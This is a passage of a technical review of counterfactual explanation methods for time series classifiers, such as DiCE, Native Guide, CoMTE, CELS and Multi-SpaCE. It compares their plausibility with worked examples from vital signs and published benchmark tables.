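| Cases where DiCE's likelihood is at least as high as CF-VAE's | 2% | | 2% | |
| Passed by the physicians | 40% | 60% | 23% | 73% |
| Mean squared difference from the original | 34.48 | 0.008 | 1.8 | 0.10 |

DiCE changed the prediction in every case, while CF-VAE failed to do so in 10 to 15 per cent of cases. However, CF-VAE scored higher on plausibility. The physicians did not rate a third method, REVISE, which searches the latent space of a generative model, because it produced valid counterfactuals for only 25 per cent of the ventilator cases and 19 per cent of the vasopressor cases.

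Each of the physicians' percentages is based on only 30 ratings, since each physician rated 40 counterfactuals, which works out to ten per method and treatment. For vasopressors, the physicians passed 7 of DiCE's 30 and 22 of CF-VAE's, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. For ventilators, they passed 12 and 18, a gap that chance could easily produce. The combined score also doesn't show how many of DiCE's counterfactuals failed because they were impossible and how many failed because they changed the wrong vital sign.

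Nagesh and colleagues represent patients both by the full hourly series and by a straight line for each vital sign, with an intercept for its starting level and a slope for its hourly change. It matters a great deal which representation DiCE was given to edit and what limits it had, but neither the main text nor the appendices state this.

The evidence suggests that the comparison with DiCE used slopes and intercepts rather than hourly values. The main text reports the classifiers' accuracy for slopes and intercepts, and an appendix covers the hourly version. The CF-VAE in the comparison took 180 seconds to train and reached 90 and 85 per cent validity, whereas the appendix gives 550 seconds and 95 and 96 per cent for the CF-VAE that works on hourly series. The impossible values also fit this reading. By default, DiCE keeps each feature within the range of the training data, so editing hourly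 oxygen readings separately could produce −98 only if the training data contained a reading that low, which would be strange.

A straight line from 98 to −98 over 48 hours has an intercept of 98, which is normal, and a slope of about −4 per hour, which can occur briefly in a patient who is getting worse. Together, they take the line below zero after 24 hours. If this is what happened, the series is impossible because two summary features were changed independently, as with the mean and the peak described earlier, and not because time points were edited separately. In that case, a permitted range on hourly readings would not have prevented the problem, because no hourly readings were edited.

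It would also be easy to repair by giving each vital sign one column for its starting value and one for its final value. Limits of 0 and 100 on both oxygen columns would then keep the whole line between 0 and 100.

The distances in the last row of the table are another reason to doubt that the experiment tests pointwise editing. In the five-point example, the one-point edit is less plausible than the coherent edit but closer to the original, whether distance is measured in absolute or squared differences. DiCE's counterfactuals were both less plausible and further away. For ventilators, their mean squared difference was more than 4,000 times that of CF-VAE, although DiCE's objective penalises distance. The diversity term, the scaling of the features or a search that stopped early might explain this, but Nagesh and colleagues do not report their settings. Their results are a good reason not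 to show physicians the output of DiCE as they ran it, but don't establish how DiCE would do on 288 hourly readings with sensible limits.

### How often pointwise edits leave the data

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) ran a cleaner test of pointwise editing in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*. They applied Wachter and colleagues' search, with its MAD-scaled distance, directly to the time points of five public single-channel datasets, using a convolutional neural network as the classifier. They compared this search with their own method, Native Guide, which copies a segment from a real series of another class.

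DiCE was meant to be included but was dropped because it did not generate diverse counterfactuals within a reasonable time, even for smaller networks. The results therefore concern the search that DiCE builds on, without the diversity term.

The pointwise counterfactuals fit the pattern in the five-point example. Their total change from the original was significantly smaller than that of its nearest unlike neighbour (the most similar training series of another class), but their largest change at any single time point was consistently larger. Delaney and colleagues attribute these large single-point changes to erratic spikes and show an ECG counterfactual full of them. The edits were often spread over several separate parts of the series.

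To test plausibility, they ran four outlier detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag whatever does not fit. Isolation forest flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, and local outlier factor flags points in sparse regions. The other two are one-class support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary around the normal data. One took the raw series as input, and the other took the matrix profile, which records how close each short segment is to its best match elsewhere in the series. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of counterfactuals flagged as outliers, first for the pointwise method and then for Native Guide.

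| Dataset | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | One-class SVM, raw series | One-class SVM, matrix profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated shapes) | 15 / 9 | 9 / 0 | 69 / 50 | 61 / 34 |
| Chinatown (traffic) | 48 / 37 | 11 / 0 | 44 / 7 | 87 / 22 |
| Coffee (light spectra) | 41 / 37 | 4 / 4 | 25 / 14 | 43 / 21 |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 28 / 26 | 22 / 2 | 50 / 16 | 44 / 13 |
| GunPoint (hand motion) | 23 / 20 | 19 / 23 | 18 / 11 | 57 / 30 |

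The pointwise search does worse in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Under the local outlier factor detector, the two methods tie on Coffee and the pointwise search does slightly better on GunPoint.

The gap varies a lot between detectors. Averaged over the datasets, it is 5 percentage points for the isolation forest, 7 for the local outlier factor, 22 for the SVM on raw series and 34 for the SVM on the matrix profile. The last of these is the only detector that works on the shape of short segments. Its larger gap would be expected if the individual values are mostly ordinary but neighbouring values do not fit together.

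The absolute percentages are less reliable. One detector flags 69 per cent of the pointwise counterfactuals for CBF, while another flags 9 per cent of the same series. The training sets contain between 20 and 100 series, which is little data for learning what is normal. The table also has no figures for real series, so each detector's false alarm rate is unknown. Delaney and colleagues also designed the method that scored best.

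*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* reports a newer comparison on 13 datasets, four of them also used in the earlier one, with more mixed results. The Wachter-style search had the smallest maximum change at any time point of the five methods tested, whereas spikes would make this value large. It was also competitive under the local outlier factor, but did clearly worse than the paper's own method under the other two detectors. Plots for GunPoint also show abrupt local distortions in its counterfactuals.

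Some of the disagreement may come from the optimiser. Delaney and colleagues used Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free method that tends to struggle with many variables, and each of their series has between 24 and 286. The spikes may therefore partly result from a poor search. But a better search would not remove the cause, because in the five-point example (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) is the exact minimum of the L1 distance, so a perfect optimiser would still return it.

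### When an impossible series is still useful

An impossible series can still be a reasonable counterfactual explanation, because it pairs an input with the model's actual output. Mothilal and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are "always truthful w.r.t. the underlying model" for this reason. Explanations such as LIME's describe a simpler stand-in model and can be wrong about the real one.

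The defence works well for people who build or audit models. A developer who sees a counterfactual with a negative heart rate learns that the system accepts impossible inputs and still returns a prediction. The obvious fix is to add an input check. Delaney and colleagues suggest showing developers which parts of a series are most open to adversarial attack. Requiring realistic counterfactuals could even hinder this work, because an attacker or a broken sensor can produce an implausible series.

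Changes that nobody can make may be informative for the same reason. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a person denied bail would have received it if they had been Caucasian. The person can't act on this, but it could indicate racial bias in the model. Similarly, Asemota and Hooker's counterfactuals that change a patient's religion are absurd as medical explanations, but a hospital would want to know that religion can help change a prediction of respiratory failure.

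One impossible counterfactual cannot show whether the model is fragile or the search took a shortcut, but the formula for the most plausible edit helps to distinguish the two. For the model that uses only the middle of five points, the smallest edit that changes the prediction is a spike, but an ordinary series would change it too. A second model uses the height of the middle point above the average of its two neighbours, with weights (0, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0). If its score must again rise by 2, the most plausible edit is (−0.09, −0.10, 1.90, −0.10, −0.09), which is still a spike and has a D² of 38.1. No ordinary series changes this model's prediction, so the impossible counterfactual shows that the model responds to something that real data almost never contain.

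A plausible counterfactual can also expose a faulty model. Nagesh and colleagues show a mistaken CF-VAE counterfactual for a patient who needed a vasopressor. To reach the prediction that no drug is needed, it lowers the patient's systolic pressure, which is medically backwards. They note that the classifier may be wrong in such cases. If the counterfactual does change the prediction, the classifier has learned something false about blood pressure in records like this one, and a physician is more likely to notice the error in a believable record than in one with negative oxygen levels.

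The defence does not extend to recourse, or to explaining a prediction to the physician who has to act on it. The training data contain no patients with a heart rate of −60, so the model's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate. A physician who concludes from the counterfactual that the model relies on heart rate may be wrong about how it makes predictions for actual patients, even though the counterfactual is accurate.

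## Does borrowing segments from real series keep the result plausible?

Taking every new value from a real series is one way to avoid impossible values. In the outlier test described above, Native Guide, which copies a segment from a series of another class, did better than a pointwise search. The copied readings occurred together in a real series, so they fit one another, but they may not fit the rest of the series being explained.

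### How Native Guide works

Native Guide first finds the nearest unlike neighbour in the training data under Euclidean distance and uses it as a donor. The donor is itself a plausible counterfactual, because it is real and belongs to another class, but it usually differs from the original at nearly every time point.

The method then finds the segment of the donor that contributes most to the classifier's prediction. For a convolutional network, Delaney and colleagues use class activation mapping, which weights each time point by its contribution to the predicted class. For other models, the weights can come from SHAP, a general method for scoring inputs. Native Guide copies a short segment with large weights into the original at the same time points and runs the classifier again. If the prediction stays the same, it lengthens the segment and repeats the test. In the worst case, the segment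 grows to the full length of the series and the method returns the donor itself, so it always finds a valid counterfactual, provided the model puts the donor in the other class.

In a dataset of light spectra from coffee beans, the copied segment covers a region that reflects caffeine content. Arabica beans contain less caffeine than Robusta beans, so a food chemist can make sense of the explanation. The user can get a second explanation for the same series by repeating the procedure with the next-nearest neighbour.

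### Jumps at the joins

Suppose the original and the donor are eight hours of systolic blood pressure, and Native Guide copies hours 4 to 6.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 118 | 120 | 119 | 121 | 120 | 118 | 119 | 120 |
| Donor | 96 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 93 |
| Counterfactual | 118 | 120 | 119 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 119 | 120 |

Neither patient's pressure ever changes by more than 4 in an hour. The counterfactual falls by 31 between hours 3 and 4 and rises by 32 between hours 6 and 7. If x is the original, n the donor and s the first copied hour, the jump into the segment is

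n(s) − x(s−1) = [n(s) − n(s−1)] + [n(s−1) − x(s−1)]

The first bracket is the donor's own hourly change, here −4. The second is the gap between the two patients just before the join, here −27. A join is smooth only where the two series are close together. Lengthening the segment moves the join, but these two patients are at least 22 apart in every hour, so any segment that starts after hour 1 begins with a jump of 24 or more. Native Guide's rule for where to cut doesn't depend on the size of the jump.

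Raising the copied readings by 27, to 115, 113 and 114, would nearly close both gaps. This keeps the donor's shape but loses the low pressure, so it helps only if the classifier responds to shape rather than level.

### Heartbeats and vital signs

Nagesh and colleagues give an example in which stitching part of a donor's heart-rate record into a patient's makes the rate drop abruptly from 150 to 50 beats per minute. They did not count how often such drops occur. They considered this stitching unsuitable for vital signs, so they left Native Guide out of the physicians' comparison.

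They do think copying could work for ECGs, for example by replacing one patient's QRS complex (the sharp spike when the heart's main chambers contract) with another's. They attribute the difference to how much vital signs vary, but the formula above suggests a more specific reason. Between waves, an ECG returns to roughly the same baseline in most patients, so a cut made there leaves almost no gap. Heart rate has no shared baseline, so if one patient stays near 150 for hours and another near 50, the gap is about 100 wherever the cut falls. Heartbeats are also easy to line up because each has a recognisable spike, whereas hour 17 of one hospital stay has no particular connection with hour 17 of another.

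Even so, some cuts in an ECG can make the result implausible. Native Guide places the edges of the borrowed segment according to the classifier's weights, so an edge can fall in the middle of a spike, where a small difference in timing produces a large difference in voltage.

### Copying whole channels

CoMTE avoids joins in time by copying whole channels. Ates, Aksar and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, developed it mainly for supercomputers, which can record thousands of channels per machine. If a classifier reports a memory leak, for instance, CoMTE might replace the falling free-memory channel with the steady one from a healthy run. It looks for the set of channels that minimises

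max(0, 0.95 − f(X′))² + λ · max(0, channels swapped − 3)

where f(X′) is the model's probability for the chosen class. Raising this probability above 0.95 brings no further gain, and swapping up to three channels costs nothing, since three is about as many as people want in an explanation.

Finding the best set of channels is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and CoMTE uses shortcuts. Its greedy search tries each remaining channel, keeps the one that raises the probability most, and repeats until the probability reaches the target. With many channels, a faster search starts from a random set, adds or removes one channel at a time, and keeps any change that does not increase the loss. CoMTE tries several donors that the model classified correctly and returns the best result.

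Ates and colleagues argue that using a real donor "guarantees that the time series in the explanation are feasible and realistic". The guarantee holds for each channel separately but not for the channels together. Suppose the original patient's blood pressure is 150 over 95 and the donor's is 85 over 50. Swapping only the systolic channel gives 85 over 95, which is impossible because systolic pressure can't be lower than diastolic, although both channels are real and neither contains a jump. On a computer, free memory from one run and used memory from another might add up to more than the machine has. Refoyo and Luengo (2025) make the same objection in *Multi-SpaCE*, that CoMTE can break the relationships between channels.

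AB-CF copies all channels together, but only within a window of time. It divides the series into fixed-length windows, ranks them by the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the classifier's prediction for each window alone, and copies them one at a time until the prediction changes. Inside the window, the blood pressure would be 85 over 50, a pair that really occurred, but every channel has a join at both edges of the window. Li, Bahri and colleagues also object in *M-CELS* (2024) that AB-CF assumes the important parts of all channels occur at the same time.

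### Choosing a segment by its pattern

Other methods choose the segment using patterns in the training data. SETS finds shapelets, short segments typical of a class, in the original series and replaces them with the donor's values at the same time points. MG-CF, which Schlegel and Seidl class as a hybrid of segment-based and instance-based methods, uses recurring patterns called motifs as its guide. DiscoX finds discords, the segments of the original least like anything in the desired class, and replaces each with the most similar segment from that class, so the replacements can come from different donors.

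A recognisable pattern may make the explanation easier to describe, but the borrowed segment may not join the rest of the series smoothly. Refoyo and Luengo compared six methods on 15 single-channel datasets using three outlier detectors, and DiscoX had the worst average rank under all three. They also show examples in which DiscoX's edits change the signal abruptly.

### Learned masks

CELS learns how much of the donor to use at each time point. It gives every time point a weight θ(t) between 0 and 1 and sets

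x′(t) = (1 − θ(t)) · x(t) + θ(t) · n(t)

A weight of 0 keeps the original reading, 1 copies the donor's, and anything in between blends them. As Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024), in *Info-CELS*, explain, the method finds the weights by gradient descent on

λ · (1 − probability of the chosen class) + average of θ(t) + average of (θ(t) − θ(t+1))²

The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last one favours gradual changes in them. CELS then sets each weight to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. M-CELS, the version for several channels, learns a weight for every cell of the grid, sets those at or below 0.5 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Info-CELS omits the thresholding step.

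The difference matters where the segments join. The first row shows weights that the search might find for the two blood pressure records above. The other rows apply each method's final step to those weights, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Largest hourly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight θ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
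| Info-CELS | 118 | 113.5 | 105.5 | 96.25 | 86 | 94.75 | 104.5 | 113.25 | 10.25 |
| M-CELS | 118 | 120 | 119 | 96.25 | 86 | 94.75 | 119 | 120 | 24.25 |
| CELS | 118 | 120 | 119 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 119 | 120 | 32 |

Rounding the weights turns a gradual blend back into the hard-edged copy from the earlier example. If both gave the same prediction, the search would select the blend, because the last two terms of its loss add up to 0.555, compared with 0.625 for the copy. However, the blend changes seven readings instead of three.

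Li and colleagues found the same effect in real heartbeat and hand-movement data, where rounding produced abrupt changes that the unrounded version avoided. Rounding also changes the series after the search ends, so the prediction can flip back to the original class. Info-CELS produced valid counterfactuals every time across seven single-channel datasets, while CELS did not always do so.

The smoothness term depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether the donor series is 2 units away or 30. In M-CELS, it compares weights across time but not across channels, so the method can copy systolic pressure without diastolic. On seven multichannel datasets, M-CELS gave the chosen class a higher probability and left more readings unchanged than the three methods Li and colleagues compared it with. Their main comparison covers validity, proximity and sparsity, but not plausibility.

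Blending can also produce a series that resembles neither source. If the donor heartbeat peaks slightly later than the original, an equal blend has two peaks of about half the height. Native Guide's alternative for such cases is a form of averaging based on dynamic time warping, which lines up similar parts of two series before combining them.

### Searching for several goals at once

Sub-SpaCE, also by Refoyo and Luengo, uses a genetic algorithm to search for a mask of zeros and ones. Each candidate mask's score rises with the probability of the chosen class and falls with the share of readings copied, the number of separate segments, and any increase in an outlier score. The outlier score comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress series and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual series less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an implausible series. Mutations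 lengthen or shorten existing segments instead of flipping mask values at random.

Multi-SpaCE extends this to several channels. Sub-SpaCE requires the user to weight the goals in advance, whereas Multi-SpaCE returns a set of counterfactuals in which none can improve on one goal without getting worse on another. It penalizes invalid candidates so heavily that any valid one beats them. For the first 75 of the search's 100 generations, all channels share one mask, so the method copies them together. In the last 25, it removes unnecessary segments from individual channels.

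To compare Multi-SpaCE with other methods, Refoyo and Luengo had to pick one counterfactual from each set. They gave a weight of 0.1 to the model's probability, 0.3 to sparsity, 0.4 to the number of segments and 0.2 to plausibility. The penalty for segments is

(number of segments / half the number of readings)^0.25

For one channel with 48 readings, the penalty on the number of segments is 0.45 for one segment and 0.54 for two. With these weights, splitting a segment in two worsens the objective by 0.034, while each reading left unchanged improves it by 0.006. Other things being equal, a split therefore improves the objective if it leaves at least six more readings unchanged, even though it doubles the number of joins from two to four. The size of the jumps at those joins affects the objective only through the autoencoder.

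The comparison used 100 test series per dataset where enough were available. The table gives the results for ten multichannel datasets. A rank of 1 is best.

| Measure | CoMTE | AB-CF | DiscoX | Multi-SpaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals, average over datasets | 98% | 56% | 36% | 100% |
| Average rank, distance from the original | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Average rank, autoencoder | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
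| Average rank, isolation forest | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.12 | 1.9 |
| Average rank, local outlier factor | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.38 | 2.3 |

DiscoX's figures cover only eight datasets because it found no valid counterfactuals for the other two. The ranks include only valid counterfactuals, so each method is judged on a different selection of series. Multi-SpaCE's lead in plausibility is largest on the autoencoder's score, which is the kind of score its search is designed to reduce. It is about level with CoMTE on the other two detectors.

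On the single-channel datasets, Native Guide had a slightly better average rank for plausibility than Multi-SpaCE under all three detectors. Multi-SpaCE's more elaborate search did produce counterfactuals closer to the original. Both methods' counterfactuals were always valid.

Refoyo and Luengo's tests of their own settings give better evidence about what harms plausibility. On eight multichannel datasets, they compared a single mask shared by all channels with a separate mask for each. At the setting that worked best for both, the shared mask had the lower outlier score on every dataset, averaging 0.54 against 0.62. Separate masks leave far more combinations to search in the same 100 generations, so an unfinished search may explain part of the gap. But the same pattern appears among the counterfactuals for one speech-movement recording, where the most plausible ones change all channels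 at the same time points and the outlier score rises as the changes spread independently across channels.

CONFETTI makes its final choices cell by cell. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. It works in four stages:

1. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour that the model assigns to its class with at least a minimum probability. If there is none, it stops.
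2. It uses class activation mapping to find the donor's most influential window, starting with a length of two time points.
3. It copies all channels in that window and lengthens the window until the counterfactual reaches the minimum probability.
4. A genetic algorithm searches within the window for a smaller set of cells to copy, looking for a high probability, few changed cells and a short distance. The method then shortens the window for as long as it keeps finding solutions.

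Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested it on seven multichannel datasets with two kinds of network. The table shows the averages for one kind, a convolutional network, at two settings of the minimum probability. TSEvo is an evolutionary method that searches for both the place and the size of each change.

| Measure | CoMTE | SETS | TSEvo | CONFETTI, minimum 0.51 | CONFETTI, minimum 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
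| Valid counterfactuals | 93% | 77% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Cells left unchanged | 54% | 2% | 1% | 85% | 81% |
| Total absolute change | 284 | 924 | 955 | 112 | 146 |
| Probability moved away from the original class | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Plausibility score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CONFETTI changes far fewer cells than the other methods, and raising the minimum probability worsens its results only slightly. The plausibility score, however, is almost uninformative. It measures how many of the five real series nearest to each counterfactual, under dynamic time warping, the model puts in the same class. A series with an impossible jump can still have five such neighbours, and every method scores 0.99, so the score can't separate good methods from bad ones.

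The last stage may make the result less plausible. After the third stage, each channel has at most two joins, and the channels agree within the window. The genetic algorithm can then restore any single cell to its original value. In the blood pressure example, restoring hour 5 turns the copied readings 88, 86, 87 into 88, 120, 87, which adds a rise of 32 and a fall of 33. If the prediction holds, this version does better on two of the three goals because it changes fewer cells and is closer to the original series. Unlike Multi-SpaCE, CONFETTI does not penalize extra segments.

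### Limits of relying on a donor

All these methods need suitable training series. Some of the standard datasets have only 20 or 30 training series, so the nearest unlike neighbour may still be distant, and a more distant donor tends to leave larger gaps at the joins. Euclidean distance adds to the problem because it compares readings at the same time point, so a heartbeat of the right shape can look very different if it starts slightly late. Ates and colleagues note that CoMTE could use dynamic time warping instead. CoMTE already tries several donors, which also helps.

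Exact copying also limits which values a counterfactual can contain. Suppose a patient's pressure is steady at 120, the donor's is steady at 80, and the model changes its prediction once the pressure is below 95. A method that only copies can only set each hour to 120 or 80. It can't produce a steady pressure of 94, so it overstates how far the pressure has to fall. Blending can reach 94 with a weight of 0.65 on the donor, but every reading still lies between those of the two patients. Refoyo and Luengo suggest using generative models to get richer changes than substitution allows.

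A donor's readings may also be wrong for the case being explained. For the earlier patient with the pacemaker, a segment with a heart rate of 50 is infeasible, however smoothly it joins. Similarly, if the donor's blood pressure fell because of a sedative, copying the pressure without the drug channel gives the original patient the drop in pressure without the sedative that caused it.

Borrowing segments also puts privacy at risk when the donor is a patient. Ates and colleagues count it as an advantage that users can look up the donor's logs and other records. That is useful for a failing computer, but in a hospital it would mean opening another patient's file. Even without that access, the explanation contains real readings from the donor. CoMTE shows whole channels, and Native Guide returns the entire series in the worst case. Someone who requests explanations for several similar patients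 could collect different segments of the same donor's record.

Blending offers little protection if the user also sees the weights, which CELS returns along with the counterfactual. For any weight above zero, the donor's reading is

n(t) = (x′(t) − (1 − θ(t)) · x(t)) / θ(t)

For hour 4 of the blended record, this gives (96.25 − 0.25 · 121) / 0.75 = 88, exactly what the donor's monitor recorded.

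## Can penalties and constraints in the search keep a series realistic?

A copied segment can contain only the donor's values. A search can instead let every reading change, as Wachter and colleagues' does, and add terms to the objective that penalize unrealistic shapes.

### Penalising jumps between readings

The simplest such penalty term grows with the change from each reading to the next. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Sulem, Donini and colleagues, 2022) uses it to explain models that detect anomalies, such as faults in a company's servers. The model flags a short window, ten time points long in the paper's experiments. A counterfactual changes the readings in that window so that the model doesn't flag it, and keeps the earlier readings fixed.

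One of their methods, ICE, minimises

prediction loss + distance from the original + λ · average of |x′(t+1) − x′(t)|

The average covers the time steps inside the suspect window. Sulem and colleagues assume that normal series are smoother than anomalous ones, which is reasonable when the anomaly is a sudden spike. Like DiCE, ICE returns a set of counterfactuals, but it has no diversity term. It runs 1,000 steps of gradient descent, collects the valid series it passes through, and returns up to 100 of them, taken at regular intervals.

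Whether such a penalty spreads a one-point edit to neighbouring readings depends on whether it sums the absolute steps between readings, as in ICE, or the squared steps. In the five-point example from earlier, every reading starts at 0 and the middle one must rise by 2. For each version of the penalty, the table shows the edit that minimises the total absolute change plus the weighted sum of the steps. Real series in that example have an average D² of 5.

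| Penalty | Best edit | Total change | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 38.1 |
| Absolute steps, weight below 2 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 38.1 |
| Absolute steps, weight above 2 | (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 10 | 4.8 |
| Squared steps, weight 1 | (0.5, 1, 2, 1, 0.5) | 5 | 12.4 |
| Squared steps, weight 5 | (1.7, 1.8, 2, 1.8, 1.7) | 9 | 4.1 |

The absolute differences between consecutive readings add up to 4 whether the series climbs to 2 and returns to 0 suddenly or gradually. A gradual hump therefore has the same penalty as a spike but changes more readings, so the search keeps the spike until the weight is high enough that shifting the whole window is better. If the differences are squared, one step of 2 adds twice as much to the penalty as two steps of 1, so the search spreads the edit over more readings. At a weight of 5, the result nearly matches the most plausible edit, (1.62,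 1.8, 2, 1.8, 1.62).

The level shift also goes unpenalized where the suspect window begins, because ICE's penalty omits the step from the last fixed reading into the window. If that reading is 0, moving the whole window to 2 creates a jump at its edge that adds nothing to the penalty.

The penalty can also remove spikes that are real. Kan, Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* that Earthquakes, a public dataset of seismic activity, consists only of zeros and isolated peaks. Suppose part of a series reads 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and has no effect on the prediction. Lowering the peak by 1 adds 1 to the distance but takes 2 off the sum of absolute steps, so any weight above one half erases the peak. At a weight of 1, the penalty would remove this real peak but keep the false spike in the first example.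 With squared steps, the same weight still shrinks the peak from 5 to 0.25.

Penalising steps in the change, x′ − x, would not affect a peak that the counterfactual leaves untouched. Sulem and colleagues do something similar in a second method, DPE, which blurs the series by replacing readings with weighted averages of their neighbours in time. DPE penalises differences in the amount of blur between consecutive time points. An average can't exceed the highest reading that goes into it, so DPE also keeps values within the range already seen. But blurring can only flatten a series, so DPE can't produce a counterfactual that needs a higher peak.

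Sulem and colleagues chose their settings to give the smoothest counterfactuals at an acceptable failure rate, then used smoothness as one of their measures of plausibility. Another was the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance to a typical forecast made from the readings before the window. On web traffic and synthetic series from Yahoo, with one of the two detectors they tested, these measures gave opposite rankings. The total of absolute steps was 1.42 for DPE, 2.26 for ICE and 3.36 for a third method, which samples forecasts and keeps the ones the detector accepts. The DTW distances were 1.23, 0.78 and 0.27, respectively. The DTW distance favours sampled forecasts, so it can't settle which method is most realistic, but the smoothest series were also the furthest from the typical forecast.

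### Choosing where changes may fall

Glacier uses weights to steer changes towards some parts of a single-channel series and away from others. Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, offer two variants. One adjusts the readings themselves, and the other adjusts an autoencoder's latent representation and decodes the result into a series. The objective, as the Python library tscf_eval implements it for the first variant, is

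w · prediction loss + (1 − w) · weighted distance from the original

Each time point has its own weight in the distance. Glacier has four settings for these weights:

- The uniform setting penalises changes equally everywhere.
- The unconstrained setting doesn't penalise them at all.
- The example-specific setting finds the segments that matter for the series being explained.
- The global setting uses the same weights for every series.

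In the example-specific setting, tscf_eval cuts the series into segments and replaces random selections of them with a background signal. A linear model then estimates how much each segment supports the current prediction. The quarter of the segments that support it least get a weight of 0, so the search can change them freely, and the rest get a weight of 1.

The weights control where a change happens but not its shape. In a free segment, the search penalizes lowering blood pressure from 120 to 20 no more than lowering it to 115. If the search works directly on the readings, only the classifier limits the changes there. Across 40 datasets, Wang and colleagues found that Glacier beat three competitors on proximity and on compactness, a measure similar to sparsity, with validity comparable to the best of them. Proximity and compactness measure how much the method changes a series, but not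 whether the changed series could occur.

TSEvo uses an evolutionary search, which needs only the model's predictions. Höllig (2025), in *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives it three goals: a small average change, few changed readings and a high probability for the chosen class. None of them concerns plausibility. The search begins with copies of the original and combines promising candidates by swapping segments between them. It also mutates candidates in three ways:

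1. It copies a segment from a random training series of another class.
2. It splits the series into frequency bands, from slow waves to fast ones, and replaces one band with that of another series.
3. It redraws a reading from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data at that time point.

The third mutation has the same flaw as the tabular methods. If pressure at hour 17 has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15 across patients, redrawing that hour in a series steady at 120 creates a jump of 12 on average. Replacing a frequency band avoids isolated jumps but slightly changes readings throughout the series. Höllig tried each mutation on ten datasets and found that each gave the most plausible results on some of them, so TSEvo selects among the three during the search.

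Kan and colleagues, who did not develop TSEvo, compared it with other methods on 20 single-channel and 10 multichannel datasets. Its counterfactuals were always valid but ranked poorly on plausibility with every classifier. In one example, from recordings of actors drawing a gun or pointing a finger, TSEvo added an abrupt hand movement and immediate return that an actor would be unlikely to make. The predictions also often depended on changes too small to see in a plot, so someone looking at one would notice only the larger edits.

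### Staying close to real series of the chosen class

The search can take a realistic shape from training data instead of having one described in advance. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) penalises the counterfactual's distance from several real series of the chosen class. The distance is measured with DTW, which tolerates shifts in time.

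Ordinary DTW tries every permitted alignment of two series and takes the lowest cost. This is awkward for gradient descent, because a small change to the series can switch which alignment is cheapest, and the distance has no gradient at the switch. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:

soft minimum of a₁, …, aₙ = −γ · ln(e^(−a₁/γ) + … + e^(−aₙ/γ))

Suppose three alignments have total distances of 1, 2 and 5. With γ = 1, the soft minimum is 0.67. The alignments contribute 72, 27 and 1 per cent of its gradient, so the search mostly follows the closest alignment, but the others still influence it. With γ = 0.1, the soft minimum is almost exactly 1, the ordinary minimum. Kostrzewa and colleagues use γ = 1.

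Their loss has four parts:

average squared change + average absolute change + λ · (max(0, τ − p) + average soft-DTW distance to k neighbours)

The first two parts keep the counterfactual close to the original and favour changing few readings. In the third, p is the model's probability for the chosen class, and the penalty stops once p reaches the threshold τ. The fourth part moves the search towards the neighbours, which are the k series of the chosen class nearest to the original. By default, λ is 1 and k is 10.

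As written, the loss gives the neighbours far more influence than one might expect from λ = 1, because it averages the changes over all readings while DTW adds up costs along the series. If 100 readings each differ by 0.5 from a single neighbour, moving them all onto the neighbour removes about 25 from the DTW part and adds only 0.75 to the first two parts. Unless the neighbours differ from one another, the loss does little to keep the search near the original.

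Kostrzewa and colleagues compared their method with Glacier's uniform setting and M-CELS, the donor-blending method from the previous section, on eight datasets. Each table cell lists results for soft-DTW, Glacier and M-CELS, in that order. The DTW column shows the average distance to the ten nearest series of the chosen class. Glacier can't handle the two multichannel datasets at the bottom.

| Dataset | Valid (%) | DTW distance | Total absolute change (L1) |
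|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 100 / 36 / 23 | 0.194 / 1.415 / 2.402 | 9.87 / 4.06 / 1.50 |
| TwoLeadECG | 100 / 23 / 97 | 0.016 / 0.064 / 0.302 | 1.45 / 0.48 / 0.25 |
| GunPoint | 98 / 0 / 43 | 0.155 / 0.436 / 2.317 | 4.48 / 0.64 / 0.13 |
| Earthquakes | 100 / 0 / 17 | 0.775 / 1.907 / 0.288 | 48.99 / 8.53 / 6.77 |
| Coffee | 100 / 46 / 100 | 0.064 / 1.024 / 0.423 | 5.98 / 9.18 / 0.53 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 100 / 2 / 47 | 0.015 / 0.054 / 0.369 | 0.87 / 0.31 / 0.18 |
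| Cricket | 100 / – / 19 | 0.810 / – / 65.924 | 475.90 / – / 54.40 |
| Epilepsy | 100 / – / 27 | 3.445 / – / 19.213 | 68.13 / – / 14.81 |

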